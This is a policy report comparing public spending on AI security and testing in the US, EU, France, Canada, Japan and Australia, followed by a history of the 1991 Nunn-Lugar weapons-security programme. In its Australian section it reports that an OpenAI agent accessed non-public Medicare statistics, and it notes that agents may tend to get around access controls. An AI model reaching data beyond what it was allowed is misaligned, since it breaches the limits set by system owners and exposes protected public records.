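None of the $48.9 billion in the three AI lines is identifiable as frontier AI security, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. Some of it secures AI in a narrow sense, because a hardened data centre makes it harder for a foreign government to steal a model or the military secrets stored beside it. But that protects the armed forces' own systems and doesn't stop criminals misusing commercial models, so it counts as purchasing under this report's definition. The classified $2.4 billion could include relevant work, but outsiders can't check. The request also has $4.5 billion for defence-wide cyber efforts, according to MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones*, but that total doesn't separate AI-enabled threats from others.

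Buying more AI doesn't necessarily lead the Pentagon to test it more thoroughly, either. Its AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. According to the military affairs publication War on the Rocks, the strategy also set up a board that can waive testing requirements that aren't set by law. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, supports faster adoption but warns against "gutting the Pentagon’s testing capacity" to achieve it.

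### Why House appropriators objected

In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a defence bill that matched the regular part of the request. But in its report, the committee called the decision to ask for the rest through reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators approve $1T defense bill, adopt ‘War Department’ renaming* (2026). The two kinds of bill go through different committees on different timetables, and one can pass while the other fails.

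The F-35 fighter request shows the risk of splitting a purchase between two bills. The administration asked for $6.9 billion in the regular budget for 32 aircraft and $9.8 billion through reconciliation for another 53. Some components, such as radars, were funded entirely through one bill or the other. The administration also assumed savings from an unsigned multi-year contract and credited all of them to the regular budget. By the committee's calculation, the regular money would buy only six aircraft if the reconciliation bill failed. Munitions had a similar problem, because many of the planned multi-year contracts needed money from both bills.

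The $46 billion may have been less exposed to this kind of mismatch, but it had no obvious fallback. At least one part, the $4.2 billion for equipment, depended entirely on reconciliation and had received no money in earlier years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*.

Appropriators also had their own authority to defend, because reconciliation bypasses their committees. Betty McCollum, the senior Democrat on the defence subcommittee, complained that the Pentagon had taken ten months to explain how it would spend the previous year's $150 billion of reconciliation money. The Cipher Brief's *Congress Questions Pentagon Spending—and the Future of Trump’s Battleship*, an opinion column, notes that Republicans shared her concern about funding the Pentagon through reconciliation. But they were less willing to act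 on it, and the committee voted 32 to 27 against a Democratic amendment to put the earlier money under the same oversight as regular appropriations.

### What the Senate committee moved

The reconciliation plan stalled well before the midterm elections. In July House Republicans proposed a framework with $60 billion for defence, about a sixth of the request, and the House adopted it by two votes. The Senate did not vote on a framework before November. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, eventually said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

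On 16 November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a regular defence bill of nearly $1.1 trillion, including almost $69 billion for programmes that the administration had wanted to fund through reconciliation. The committee's Republicans said the change would "provide stable, sustainable, and predictable funding for critical capabilities", MeriTalk reports. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defence subcommittee, argued that deterrence needs investment every year rather than single infusions of cash. *1,1 трлн. долара за отбрана*, a Bulgarian news report on the bill, also gives a simpler explanation: few people expected the $350 billion sought through reconciliation to pass. The two explanations are compatible, because senators who want a missile defence system to survive have good reason to put it in the bill most likely to become law.

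The move mostly benefited weapons programmes. The Senate bill gives the Golden Dome missile defence system $9.4 billion, though the administration had requested only $400 million in regular funding. MeriTalk also lists autonomous systems and munitions among the programmes the committee moved, but does not mention AI infrastructure. If funding for the data centres was not moved, it still depends on a reconciliation bill that has little chance of passing.

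The committee kept the total close to the regular request, so it also had to fit the $69 billion within that total. That may be one reason its bill gives service members a 3.6% pay rise rather than the 5% to 7% the administration proposed.

President Trump urged the Senate to pass the full $350 billion before Democrats took over in January. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, said it was an "open question" whether he had the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*). By 3 December he was preparing to attach defence measures to the December stopgap instead. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) describes a possible deal in which Democrats would support money for munitions in return for limits on the war with Iran. Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst cited in the same article, saw "zero" chance that Congress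 would approve even the $1.15 trillion in regular funding.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, began with an executive order in November 2025. Officials compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it had no defined budget. Although it is not a frontier AI security programme, it shows how much money a president's personal backing can secure for AI.

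For 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. Both chambers rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The Senate committee's draft instead allows up to about $467.8 million for Genesis Mission work across three of the department's offices, which is 39% of the request, although the two figures cover different things. Congress was willing to fund some of the research but not to give the new office its own large budget. Until a 2027 bill passes, the department has to operate at 2026 funding levels.

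The administration has more control over money that Congress has already provided. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion for AI in science. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. Total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027, so much of the AI money would come at the expense of other science. A president can therefore expand a favoured programme quickly, but mostly by taking money from agencies whose supporters will want it back.

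Companies have contributed computing and access to models, and about 15 federal agencies have joined. But Darío Gil, who directs the programme, told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding". He expects Genesis to take a decade and said it can't succeed at the intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own. Like the Commerce testing centre, Genesis began without a law of its own. It has far more money than the centre, but neither programme can plan for ten years on a president's support alone.

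### CISA's budget and staff

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the owners of power grids, hospitals and water systems defend their networks. It is the closest American equivalent to the protective half of Britain's AI security package, although most of its work is not specific to AI.

Congress gave CISA about $2.87 billion for 2024. The Trump administration's first budget proposed cutting the agency by nearly $500 million for 2026, and Congress accepted only part of that cut. But the administration didn't need Congress's agreement to shrink the workforce. CISA kept most of its budget while losing nearly a third of its staff through resignations, buyouts and transfers, going from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 by the end of the year.

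The Senate committee's 2027 proposal would give CISA about $2.68 billion, $77 million more than in 2026, according to MeriTalk. That is still about 7% less than in 2024 in cash terms, and roughly 13% less in real terms if prices rose by 2.5% a year. The committee also wants to restrict how the administration uses the money. It proposes more than $60 million for hiring into critical posts, at least ten regional offices, and a cyber security adviser for every state and territory. If each new employee cost $200,000 a year, $60 million would pay for 300 people, less than a third of the number who left the agency.

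AI-enabled attacks became an argument for rebuilding CISA. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November that Congress should check whether the agency had enough staff and investment to keep up with new threats to hospitals, electricity and water. The Senate proposal would reserve at least $5 million for using AI to probe civilian agencies' defences, partly to help them secure their own AI systems and resist attackers who use AI. This is the most clearly identifiable AI security funding in the budgets discussed here. It amounts to 0.2% of CISA's proposed budget and about one nine-thousandth of what the Pentagon wants for data centres.

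Lawmakers who are concerned about AI risks don't always add money to address them. Senate appropriators also warned that AI models could exploit unknown software flaws at banks, which might threaten the financial system. They asked the Treasury for a briefing within 180 days, but according to MeriTalk they left the account for the Treasury's own cyber security at $59 million, the same as in 2026.

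Gottheimer has also introduced a bill that would bring frontier model testing into the defence budget. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, access to powerful models before release, so that it could check them for abilities useful in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on appropriations, because models could be released untested if the NSA had too few staff to finish its reviews on time.

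### The Technology Modernization Fund

Old computer systems are often difficult to repair when someone finds a flaw in them, and AI models are making it faster to find flaws. In 2017 Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund to help civilian agencies replace such systems. MeriTalk traces its funding partly from a July 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor:

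| Fiscal year | Money from Congress, $ million |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 100 |
| 2019 to 2021 | 25 a year |
| 2021, pandemic relief law | 1,000 |
| 2023 | 50 |
| 2024 | −100 (money taken back) |
| 2026 | 5 |
| 2027, House and Senate proposals | 5 |

The pandemic relief law supplied almost nine-tenths of the net total up to 2026. Its supporters could cite the SolarWinds breach, discovered a few months before the law passed, in which Russian hackers had entered several federal departments through a software update. Three years after the law passed, Congress took back twice as much as it had provided in 2023.

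The White House requested no new money for the fund for 2027. Instead, it proposed letting agencies transfer up to $100 million a year of their uncommitted money into the fund, which would then depend on what agencies had left over.

Because Congress has provided so little, the fund has relied more on repayments from the agencies it helps. In February 2024 it began requiring agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, and since May 2025 it has given priority to projects that repay everything. Partial repayment remains possible for urgent cyber security work, but the rule still favours projects that save money over projects that prevent attacks. An agency that replaces an expensive old payroll system can repay the fund out of lower running costs, but preventing a break-in doesn't free up any money for repayment.

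### Whether the defence label protects a programme

People who want stable funding for AI security sometimes suggest moving it into the defence budget, because they assume Congress is less likely to cut anything labelled defence. The draft bills for 2027 support that assumption for defence as a whole.

| | 2026 | 2027 draft | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular defence bill (Senate) | $838.7bn | nearly $1,100bn | about +30% |
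| CISA (Senate) | $2.60bn | $2.68bn | +3% |
| Technology Modernization Fund (both chambers) | $5m | $5m | 0% |
| NIST's laboratories (House) | $844m | $725m | −14% |

The House also favours defence across its spending bills, which would raise total spending by $162 billion while holding non-defence spending flat, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *House FY 2027 Appropriations Would Increase Spending Topline by $162 Billion*. Besides the defence label, the war with Iran may also explain this preference, because it has used up munitions that even many Democrats want to replace.

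Individual defence programmes are much less safe. The House committee cut funding for the Army's new infantry fighting vehicle from $547 million to $33 million, and cut the budget for a maritime patrol aircraft by a third. But it fully funded the E-7, a radar plane that the Air Force had tried to cancel. The war had shown a need for the plane, and its likely base is in Oklahoma, the home state of the committee's chairman. The $46 billion for AI was labelled as defence spending and the president supported it, but it was still not included in a regular bill.

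A $27 million testing programme could be funded from a $1.1 trillion defence bill with little loss to other programmes. That is an advantage over the Commerce Department, where the cuts to other laboratories would be noticeable. But a programme that small would also be easy to drop, unless a committee chairman or a senior officer wanted to keep it.

Defence programmes may have to produce savings from AI. The House bill would let the defence secretary cut $1 billion across the department on the assumption that AI tools will save that much, according to the *FY27 Defense Bill Summary* by House Appropriations Committee Democrats, who oppose the provision. If the tools save less, the secretary would have to find the rest elsewhere.

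### Who pays after the first year

Critics usually object that one-off money starts programmes that nobody has agreed to maintain. The Pentagon's experience with the 2025 reconciliation law supports this objection. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) describes how the department built its 2026 budget around an expected $151 billion before Congress passed the law. Lawmakers intended the money to last up to ten years, but the department planned to use all of it in one year. A year later, it asked for more than twice as much through reconciliation again.

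The AI data centres would also have brought large later costs. If half of the $46 billion went on chips and the Pentagon replaced them every five years, the replacements would average $4.6 billion a year, well above CISA's entire budget, not counting electricity or staff. A future Congress would have to find that money in the regular defence bill or let the equipment become obsolete.

One-off money can also weaken a programme's claim on the regular budget. For 2026 Congress left the two main immigration enforcement agencies out of regular appropriations, and a reconciliation law gave them $69.5 billion to replace their base funding until 2029. This protected them from yearly disputes with Democrats, but when the money runs out, their supporters may have to win back a regular budget from a Congress used to spending those funds elsewhere. The House has already proposed $28 billion in regular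 funding for 2027, which would preserve their regular budget and, together with the reconciliation money, roughly double their normal annual funding.

The Pentagon is right that some costs occur only once, such as building a factory or a secure laboratory. A testing body could reasonably use a single large grant to buy computers or fit out a building for classified work, but not to hire permanent evaluators.

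## The European Union, France, Canada, Japan and Australia

Britain's institute had £60 million a year before its 2026 increase, and the American centre may spend up to $10 million. Five other governments have public bodies for testing advanced AI systems, and as far as can be established, they spend much less than Britain does.

| | Sum and period | Per year | Staff | Paid through | Public finances at the time | Change by late 2026 |
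|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office | €46.5m at first, period unclear | about €9m to €15m (estimate) | over 140, with 71 in enforcement | European Commission | Fixed ceilings until 2027 | About 40 more posts planned |
| France: INESIA | none announced | – | drawn from four existing bodies | Prime minister's office and economy ministry | No 2025 budget; deficit near 6% of GDP | No sum announced |
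| Canada: AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years | C$10m (€6m) | – | Innovation ministry | Deficit about 1.3% of GDP | Savings review, effect unclear |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | no separate sum | about ¥450m (€2.5m), salaries only (estimate) | about 30 | Agency of the economy ministry | Debt over 200% of GDP | Plan to double staff |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | A$29.8m over four years | A$7.5m (€4m) | – | Industry department | Deficit about 1.3% of GDP | New regulator, no sum announced |

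The euro conversions use approximate exchange rates from late 2025, and a dash means there is no reliable figure. The two estimates are based on staff numbers and assumed pay.

### Posts and programmes in Brussels

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office in 2024 inside its digital directorate, mostly by regrouping units and posts it already had. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half of the British institute's initial £100 million. The comparison understates the gap, because the office also promotes AI. According to the Commission, the office's six units include one each for robotics, health and "societal good".

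Only part of the European Commission's AI Office works on frontier AI security. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that the safety unit had just over 40 people in 2026. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across the safety and regulation units, which enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

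The EU's administrative budget pays the salaries of AI Office officials, and spending programmes pay for outside work. In 2025 the office invited bids for technical help worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the six lots each cover a type of large-scale risk, such as chemical and biological weapons. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) traces the money to the Digital Europe Programme, which predates the office.

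The 71 people cost roughly €6 million a year, at €80,000 each. That rate comes from the Commission's request for 2,500 more staff across all its work from 2028 to 2034, at a cost of €1.4 billion, and assumes everyone starts at once. New staff would arrive gradually, which would make the true cost per person higher, so the estimate is probably low. The outside contracts add €3 million a year if they run for three years, or €9 million if they run for one, which brings the total to about €9 million or €15 million a year.

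From 2 August 2026, the office could demand information from developers of general-purpose models, require access to the models and impose fines. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July also made the office solely responsible for AI systems whose provider built the underlying model. The original proposal, which the Council of the EU circulated, let the Commission charge providers for certain tests of high-risk systems, but those fees would not pay for the general supervision of frontier models.

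The staff did not arrive in time for these duties. In November 2025, MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to hire 53 more people. In summer 2026 the Commission was still advertising, for about 40 contract posts during 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) makes the posts conditional on both the 2027 budget and the long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The first contract lasts one year, with extensions up to six. Someone hired in mid-2027 would therefore need a renewal in 2028, the first year of a long-term budget that governments haven't agreed on.

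Competition from better-funded testers makes it harder for the EU's AI Office to keep staff. Transformer found that at least two members of the office moved to the British institute in 2025.

### What the long-term budget would change

The 2027 budget turned out less badly for the office than it might have. In their opening position in September 2026, the Council of the EU's *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026), the member states' governments proposed cutting €55 million from the Commission's request for Digital Europe, six times the value of the office's whole tender. They also wanted stable staff numbers and a total budget about €1 billion below the Commission's figure. The deal with the European Parliament in November was only about €0.2 billion below that figure, according to Darik News' *Европарламентът и държавите членки договориха бюджет на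 ЕС от 199,7 млрд. евро*. Most of the proposed cuts must have disappeared, though the total doesn't show whether Digital Europe got its €55 million back.

The talks on the 2028 to 2034 budget matter more, because the EU can't run a deficit in its ordinary budget and the seven-year ceilings therefore limit what the AI Office can do. On 21 November, António Costa, who chairs the leaders' summits, proposed a total of €1,582 billion, 10.2% below the Commission's plan. According to Prompt Media's *Liderii UE nu au ajuns la un acord privind bugetul multianual 2028-2034* (2026), his version would still raise spending on competitiveness by 120% and on defence by 232% compared with 2021 to 2027. The Commission wants to merge Digital Europe into a new competitiveness fund. Money for the office's outside contracts would then come from the fastest-growing part of the budget, but the contracts would compete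 there with chip factories and space projects.

Antena 3's *Bruxelles-ul trebuie să strângă cureaua*, which draws on reporting by Politico, says that nine governments want the Commission to drop its request for 2,500 extra staff, and that running costs look like the easiest item to cut. The Commission had justified the request partly by a shortage of specialists in IT security and AI, according to heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*. The office could therefore end up with more money for contractors but too few staff to tell them what to test or to judge the results. A fine against a large AI company would also almost certainly lead to a court case, which the Commission can't leave to contractors.

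The growing part of the budget could also be cut. 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper, reports that an Irish compromise in October cut 13% from the Commission's plan for competitiveness, prosperity and security, but only 3% from farming and regional aid. Seventeen states defend those older programmes. At the November summit, seven others, including Germany and the Netherlands, demanded deeper cuts and refused to join small-group talks, according to Report's *Boycott of negotiations, deep divisions* (2026). The leaders will try again on 17 December. If they have no deal by the end of 2027, the EU treaty extends that year's spending ceilings, much like an American continuing resolution. But Digital Europe's legal basis ends in 2027, so legislators would have to renew it separately.

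### France's institute without a budget

France launched its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a government dossier from the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, calls it a first in Europe, but the British institute opened in 2023.

INESIA, France's national institute for assessing and securing AI, is an arrangement between existing organisations. LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory, lists itself as a member alongside the cyber security agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes INESIA's purpose as bringing together bodies "already in existence". An interview published by Inria, *On the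 importance of a national AI strategy*, indicates that INESIA has no legal personality, so it can't employ people or hold a budget in its own name. Any money for it would have to go to one of the members or to the two departments in charge: the economy ministry's enterprise directorate and the SGDSN, the prime minister's defence and security secretariat.

The fiscal crisis is an obvious explanation. Parliament had brought down the government in December 2024 in a dispute over the social security budget, and when INESIA opened, France was running on a special law that mostly kept existing services going. A new institute with its own funding would have been hard to create at that time. The Cour des comptes (2025), France's public audit court, found that tighter public finances and the need to move money to generative AI had also changed the budget and timetable of the national AI strategy after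 2021.

But according to Inria's interview, the partners had already been working together on evaluation for over a year, under even older agreements. The government may well have chosen a network because the expertise was already there. LNE alone reports more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, on language, images and robotics, though that experience doesn't necessarily carry over to testing whether a frontier model can help someone make a weapon. France also had money for other AI work. The Cour des comptes puts state investment in the strategy's second phase at €1.1 billion, mainly for spreading AI through the economy.

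The 2026 budget plans shifted resources towards security during a squeeze. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, put the SGDSN's funding at €318 million, €23 million more than the year before. The secretariat was due to gain 18 posts while three neighbouring bodies lost 25, according to another Sénat report on the same budget. However, the secretariat also runs ANSSI, classified government networks and a service that tracks foreign disinformation, any of which could have absorbed the increase. INESIA probably began with little or no new money, and the 2026 totals can't show whether that changed.

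### Canada's five-year promise

Justin Trudeau's government promised C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute in its April 2024 budget. This was about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package, most of which was for computing power. The institute opened in November 2024 within the innovation ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. It commissions much of its research from the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research charity.

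Canada could afford more at the time. The budget forecast a deficit of about C$40 billion, or 1.3% of GDP, smaller than that of any other large rich economy except, in some years, Germany. The position worsened quickly after Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025. That summer his finance minister asked departments for savings of 7.5% in 2026-27, 10% in 2027-28 and 15% in 2028-29. In November the government forecast a deficit of C$78 billion.

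If the institute received C$10 million every year and had to save the same percentages, it would lose C$3.25 million over the three years, or 6.5% of the original promise. The ministry can distribute its savings differently, though, so it could spare the institute or cut its funding by much more.

The same November budget provided over C$900 million for public AI computing. In June 2025, Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, had said the country would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits. A cut to the institute alongside that investment would therefore reflect ministers' preferences as well as the deficit. The risk is greater in 2029, when the five years end just after the deepest round of savings.

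### Japan's borrowed staff

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry that also works on cyber security. The agency provides the secretariat and depends heavily on a government grant, so the institute's direct funding is hard to separate from the rest of the agency's budget. At an assumed ¥15 million a year for each of its roughly 30 staff, the institute would spend about ¥450 million a year on salaries.

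Other parts of government contribute people and expertise. The institute works with the Cabinet Office, the communications ministry and the national cyber security centre, among others, and with public research bodies such as RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics. These contributions appear in other organisations' accounts, and those organisations can withdraw them. A ministry that lends an engineer for two years may want the engineer back just as testing becomes urgent.

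Japan's public debt is more than twice its annual GDP, and debt service takes about a quarter of the national budget. Yet in December 2025 Sanae Takaichi's government said it would double the institute's staff and eventually aim for about 200 people, on the British model. At the same assumed cost per person, 200 salaries would total ¥3 billion a year, in a budget of over ¥120 trillion. Debt this large evidently doesn't stop a government from planning a larger institute, although the staffing target doesn't guarantee that the people will be hired.

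### Australia before the Medicare breach

In May 2024, Australia joined other governments in Seoul in a commitment on AI safety. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, cited that commitment when he announced the institute in late 2025, according to an Australian Government transcript. That December's mid-year budget update provided the funding, and the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* lists A$29.8 million to establish the institute.

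iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* reports nearly A$30 million a year for four years, followed by A$7.9 million a year from 2029-30. That would mean almost A$120 million and then a cut of nearly three-quarters, so the article has probably mistaken the four-year total for a yearly amount. Read as a total, A$29.8 million averages A$7.5 million a year, close to the later figure. The Australian institute is small, but unlike the Canadian one it has a budget with no end date.

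The same update provided A$225 million for the government's own use of AI, more than seven times as much. In April 2026 a member of parliament called for up to A$100 million a year, which he compared with a federal budget of A$735 billion, in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*. The May budget did not include a comparable increase.

### Whether the breach brought money

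On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information on health spending got into non-public statistics on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that experts then called for more money and staff for the institute and for the Office of AI, which the government created in July to oversee national standards.

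Mallesons' *Federal Budget 2026-27* lists A$160.4 million for cyber security at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's payments. The government announced this funding in May, before the agent entered the portal, so the breach could not have prompted it.

In response to the breach, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced on 10 November a new regulator that will assess models independently, check developers' safeguards and impose heavy penalties. Companies will have to report security incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the review into the breach, according to صدى البلد's *بعد واقعة مرتبطة بـ OpenAI.. أستراليا تفرض رقابة إلزامية وعقوبات*. Neither article gives a budget for the regulator or mentions more money for the institute.

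Some of this would have happened anyway. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the government was already discussing tighter regulation before the disclosure and preparing AI laws for 2027. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the breach had confirmed the government's existing priorities, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Ministers have an interest in saying so, because otherwise they would have to admit they were late. The breach most plausibly sped up the reporting duty and made it easier to defend a regulator with real penalties.

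A new regulator that assesses models will need evaluators, and Australia already has an institute that tests models. The government could give the institute more money to work for the regulator, or build a second team and leave the institute's funding at A$7.5 million. Its first regular opportunity to decide is the mid-year budget update, normally due in December. Until then, the Australian case is evidence that an incident can change the law quickly, but not that it increases a testing budget.

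### Why the budgets are small

Fiscal strain explains little of the difference in how much countries spend on their AI institutes. Canada and Australia each spend about 15 euro cents per resident a year, while Britain spends about a euro. Yet Canada and Australia had deficits of about 1.3% of GDP when they made their grants, while Britain was borrowing around 5%.

Budget strain can still matter inside a ministry, where most of the money is already committed. The best evidence would be a record showing that the institute asked for a specific sum and the finance ministry refused for lack of money. The pattern of cuts would also help identify the cause. If Canada's innovation ministry cut every research programme by the same percentage, strain would be the likely cause. Low priority would be a better explanation if the ministry halved the institute's budget but left its own AI investment funds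 alone.

A small country can sensibly rely on British and American testing, up to a point. A model that is dangerous in Britain is likely to be dangerous elsewhere, and repeating every test would waste the time of scarce specialists. Testing bodies from all five jurisdictions belong to an international network that has run joint exercises, including one in 2025 on how models behave in languages such as Japanese, French and Kiswahili. A government that deliberately relied on others would pay for this kind of testing, which foreign testers might neglect, and for enough experts to understand the results it receives. It would also need a dependable right to receive those results.

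The Medicare breach exposed another limit of foreign testing. British evaluators may discover that an agent tends to get around access controls, but they won't find the weak point in an Australian portal.

Events in 2026 offered a partial test of whether governments were relying on American and British testing. The American centre stopped publishing its safety reports, and President Trump's September request to developers put Britain's early access to new models in doubt. Governments that had consciously built their plans on this testing had a strong reason to expand their own. The EU's call for 40 more staff was not a response to these events, because the Commission had issued it in July, and Australia said it was the breach that led to its regulator. These cases don't prove that governments weren't relying on the testing, since budgets take months to change and Britain soon regained its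 access.

The explanation that AI security is a low priority fits Canada and Australia best, because both found far more money for other AI spending at about the same time. It fits the EU less well, because the Commission has asked for more staff and the member states resist paying for them. In France, the crisis at least made a separate institute harder to fund, but nobody outside government can measure the effect without knowing how much INESIA's four members requested and received in the 2025 budget.

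## Paying to secure Soviet weapons during the 1991 recession

The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, through which the United States helped secure and destroy weapons in the former Soviet Union, has a much longer record than any AI testing body. It began in the autumn of 1991, when unemployment was rising and many Americans wanted the government to spend money at home, but Congress funded it for more than twenty years. Its sponsors were Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican.

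### The billion dollars that failed

In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Les Aspin, Nunn's counterpart in the House, proposed taking $1 billion from a $291 billion defence bill for humanitarian aid to the Soviet Union. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Defense Funds Asked for Soviets*, he argued that the main danger was no longer a Soviet attack but "chaos in a nation with 30,000 nuclear weapons". The Pentagon immediately opposed the proposal.

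Budget rules left few other sources of money. A 1990 agreement between Congress and President George H. W. Bush had set spending ceilings, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported in September that lawmakers were thinking of declaring Soviet aid an emergency to exempt it. But Democrats would almost certainly have demanded the same exemption for unemployment benefits. On 10 September, the Senate also voted 69 to 28 against moving $3 billion from defence to domestic programmes (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

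Nunn and Aspin privately negotiated a broader package with the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, and two White House advisers, then added it to the defence bill as House and Senate negotiators were finishing their work. The package would have let the president spend up to $1 billion of Pentagon money on food, medicine and the conversion of Soviet military industry, including retraining for officers and weapons scientists.

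The aid plan came at a bad time politically. On 5 November Harris Wofford, a Democrat who had campaigned on domestic needs, unexpectedly won a Senate election in Pennsylvania. Two days later Bob Dole, the Senate Republican leader, and several colleagues told Cheney that Republicans would vote against the whole defence bill if the aid stayed in it. The Los Angeles Times' *Democrats Warn They May Drop Soviet Aid Package* (1991) also quotes Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, who said he could hardly defend the plan when thousands of defence workers in his state had lost their jobs. Democrats had spent weeks attacking Bush for travelling abroad while he blocked unemployment benefits, so Republicans could easily accuse them of hypocrisy for backing the aid.

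Aspin thought a public request from Bush might still save the package. The administration would say only that it had "no objection", and on 13 November Nunn withdrew the package. According to the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill*, Nunn complained that colleagues in both parties agreed with him but said their constituents wanted help for Americans first.

### The Senate changes its mind

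Twelve days later, on 25 November, the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the president use up to $500 million of defence money to help destroy Soviet weapons. The Senate's list of votes confirms the count and date.

Private briefings partly explain this reversal. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who later became defence secretary, briefed senators from both parties on a study of how control over the Soviet weapons might fail. Senators had also met Soviet officials and scientists who wanted help. Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican, says in the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) that a delegation under the Soviet deputy minister for atomic energy had made a "very compelling case" for technical and financial assistance. David Boren, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, cited significant warnings from American intelligence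 agencies.

But the senators were also voting on a different plan. The new amendment cost half as much and covered only weapons, leaving food aid to a separate amendment. It also no longer endangered the defence bill, which the House had passed on 18 November and the Senate on the 22nd. The House date comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Roll Call 400* (1991); the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Approves Defense Bill That Blocks B-2s, Expands SDI* incorrectly gave it as the 15th. Party leaders had also agreed to a truce. Dole supported the amendment and asked Democrats not to attack Bush for spending the money, and Al Gore, then a Democratic senator, agreed that such attacks would be unfair. The briefings may have persuaded senators that the danger was real, but most of them probably also needed a plan they could defend to voters at home.

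Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, told the Senate that the day's debate had persuaded him to support the spending. He explained, for his constituents' benefit, that he usually voted against foreign aid but did not regard this as foreign aid. He said destroying Soviet weapons would let the United States spend less on defence and more on its own infrastructure.

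The record of the food vote is less clear. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* reports that senators also approved $200 million for an airlift, by 87 to 7. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1991) lists that count for a different amendment, which asked the president to consult Congress about a long-term plan for the Soviet republics. The newspaper may have confused the two. House and Senate negotiators then reduced the combined $700 million to $500 million, including $400 million for weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Approves Soviet Aid Package*.

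### Permission to move money

The amendment could not provide any money because Nunn and Lugar had attached it to a bill about a treaty on conventional forces, not an appropriations bill. Byrd pointed out that Congress had only one suitable appropriations bill left before it adjourned, an emergency supplemental for natural disasters and the Gulf War. He did not want the programme to pass and then wait months for funds, so he added a sentence urging the negotiators on that bill to include the necessary permission.

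Congress therefore used two laws. The *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*, dated 12 December 1991, created the programme but made its funding depend on an appropriations law. *H.J.RES.157* (1991), an emergency supplemental appropriations law, then allowed the defence secretary to transfer up to $400 million from existing accounts for the armed forces' daily operations and maintenance and from working capital accounts, which Pentagon units use to buy goods and services from one another.

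The choice of a transfer affected who would have to give something up, and when:

| Way to provide $400 million | Total spending | Who gives something up |
|---|---|---|
| New appropriation under a full ceiling | Unchanged | Programmes that Congress cuts in the same bill |
| Emergency money outside the ceiling | Rises by $400m | Nobody at first, but other causes demand the same exemption |
| Transfer within the defence budget | Unchanged | Defence accounts that the Pentagon chooses later |

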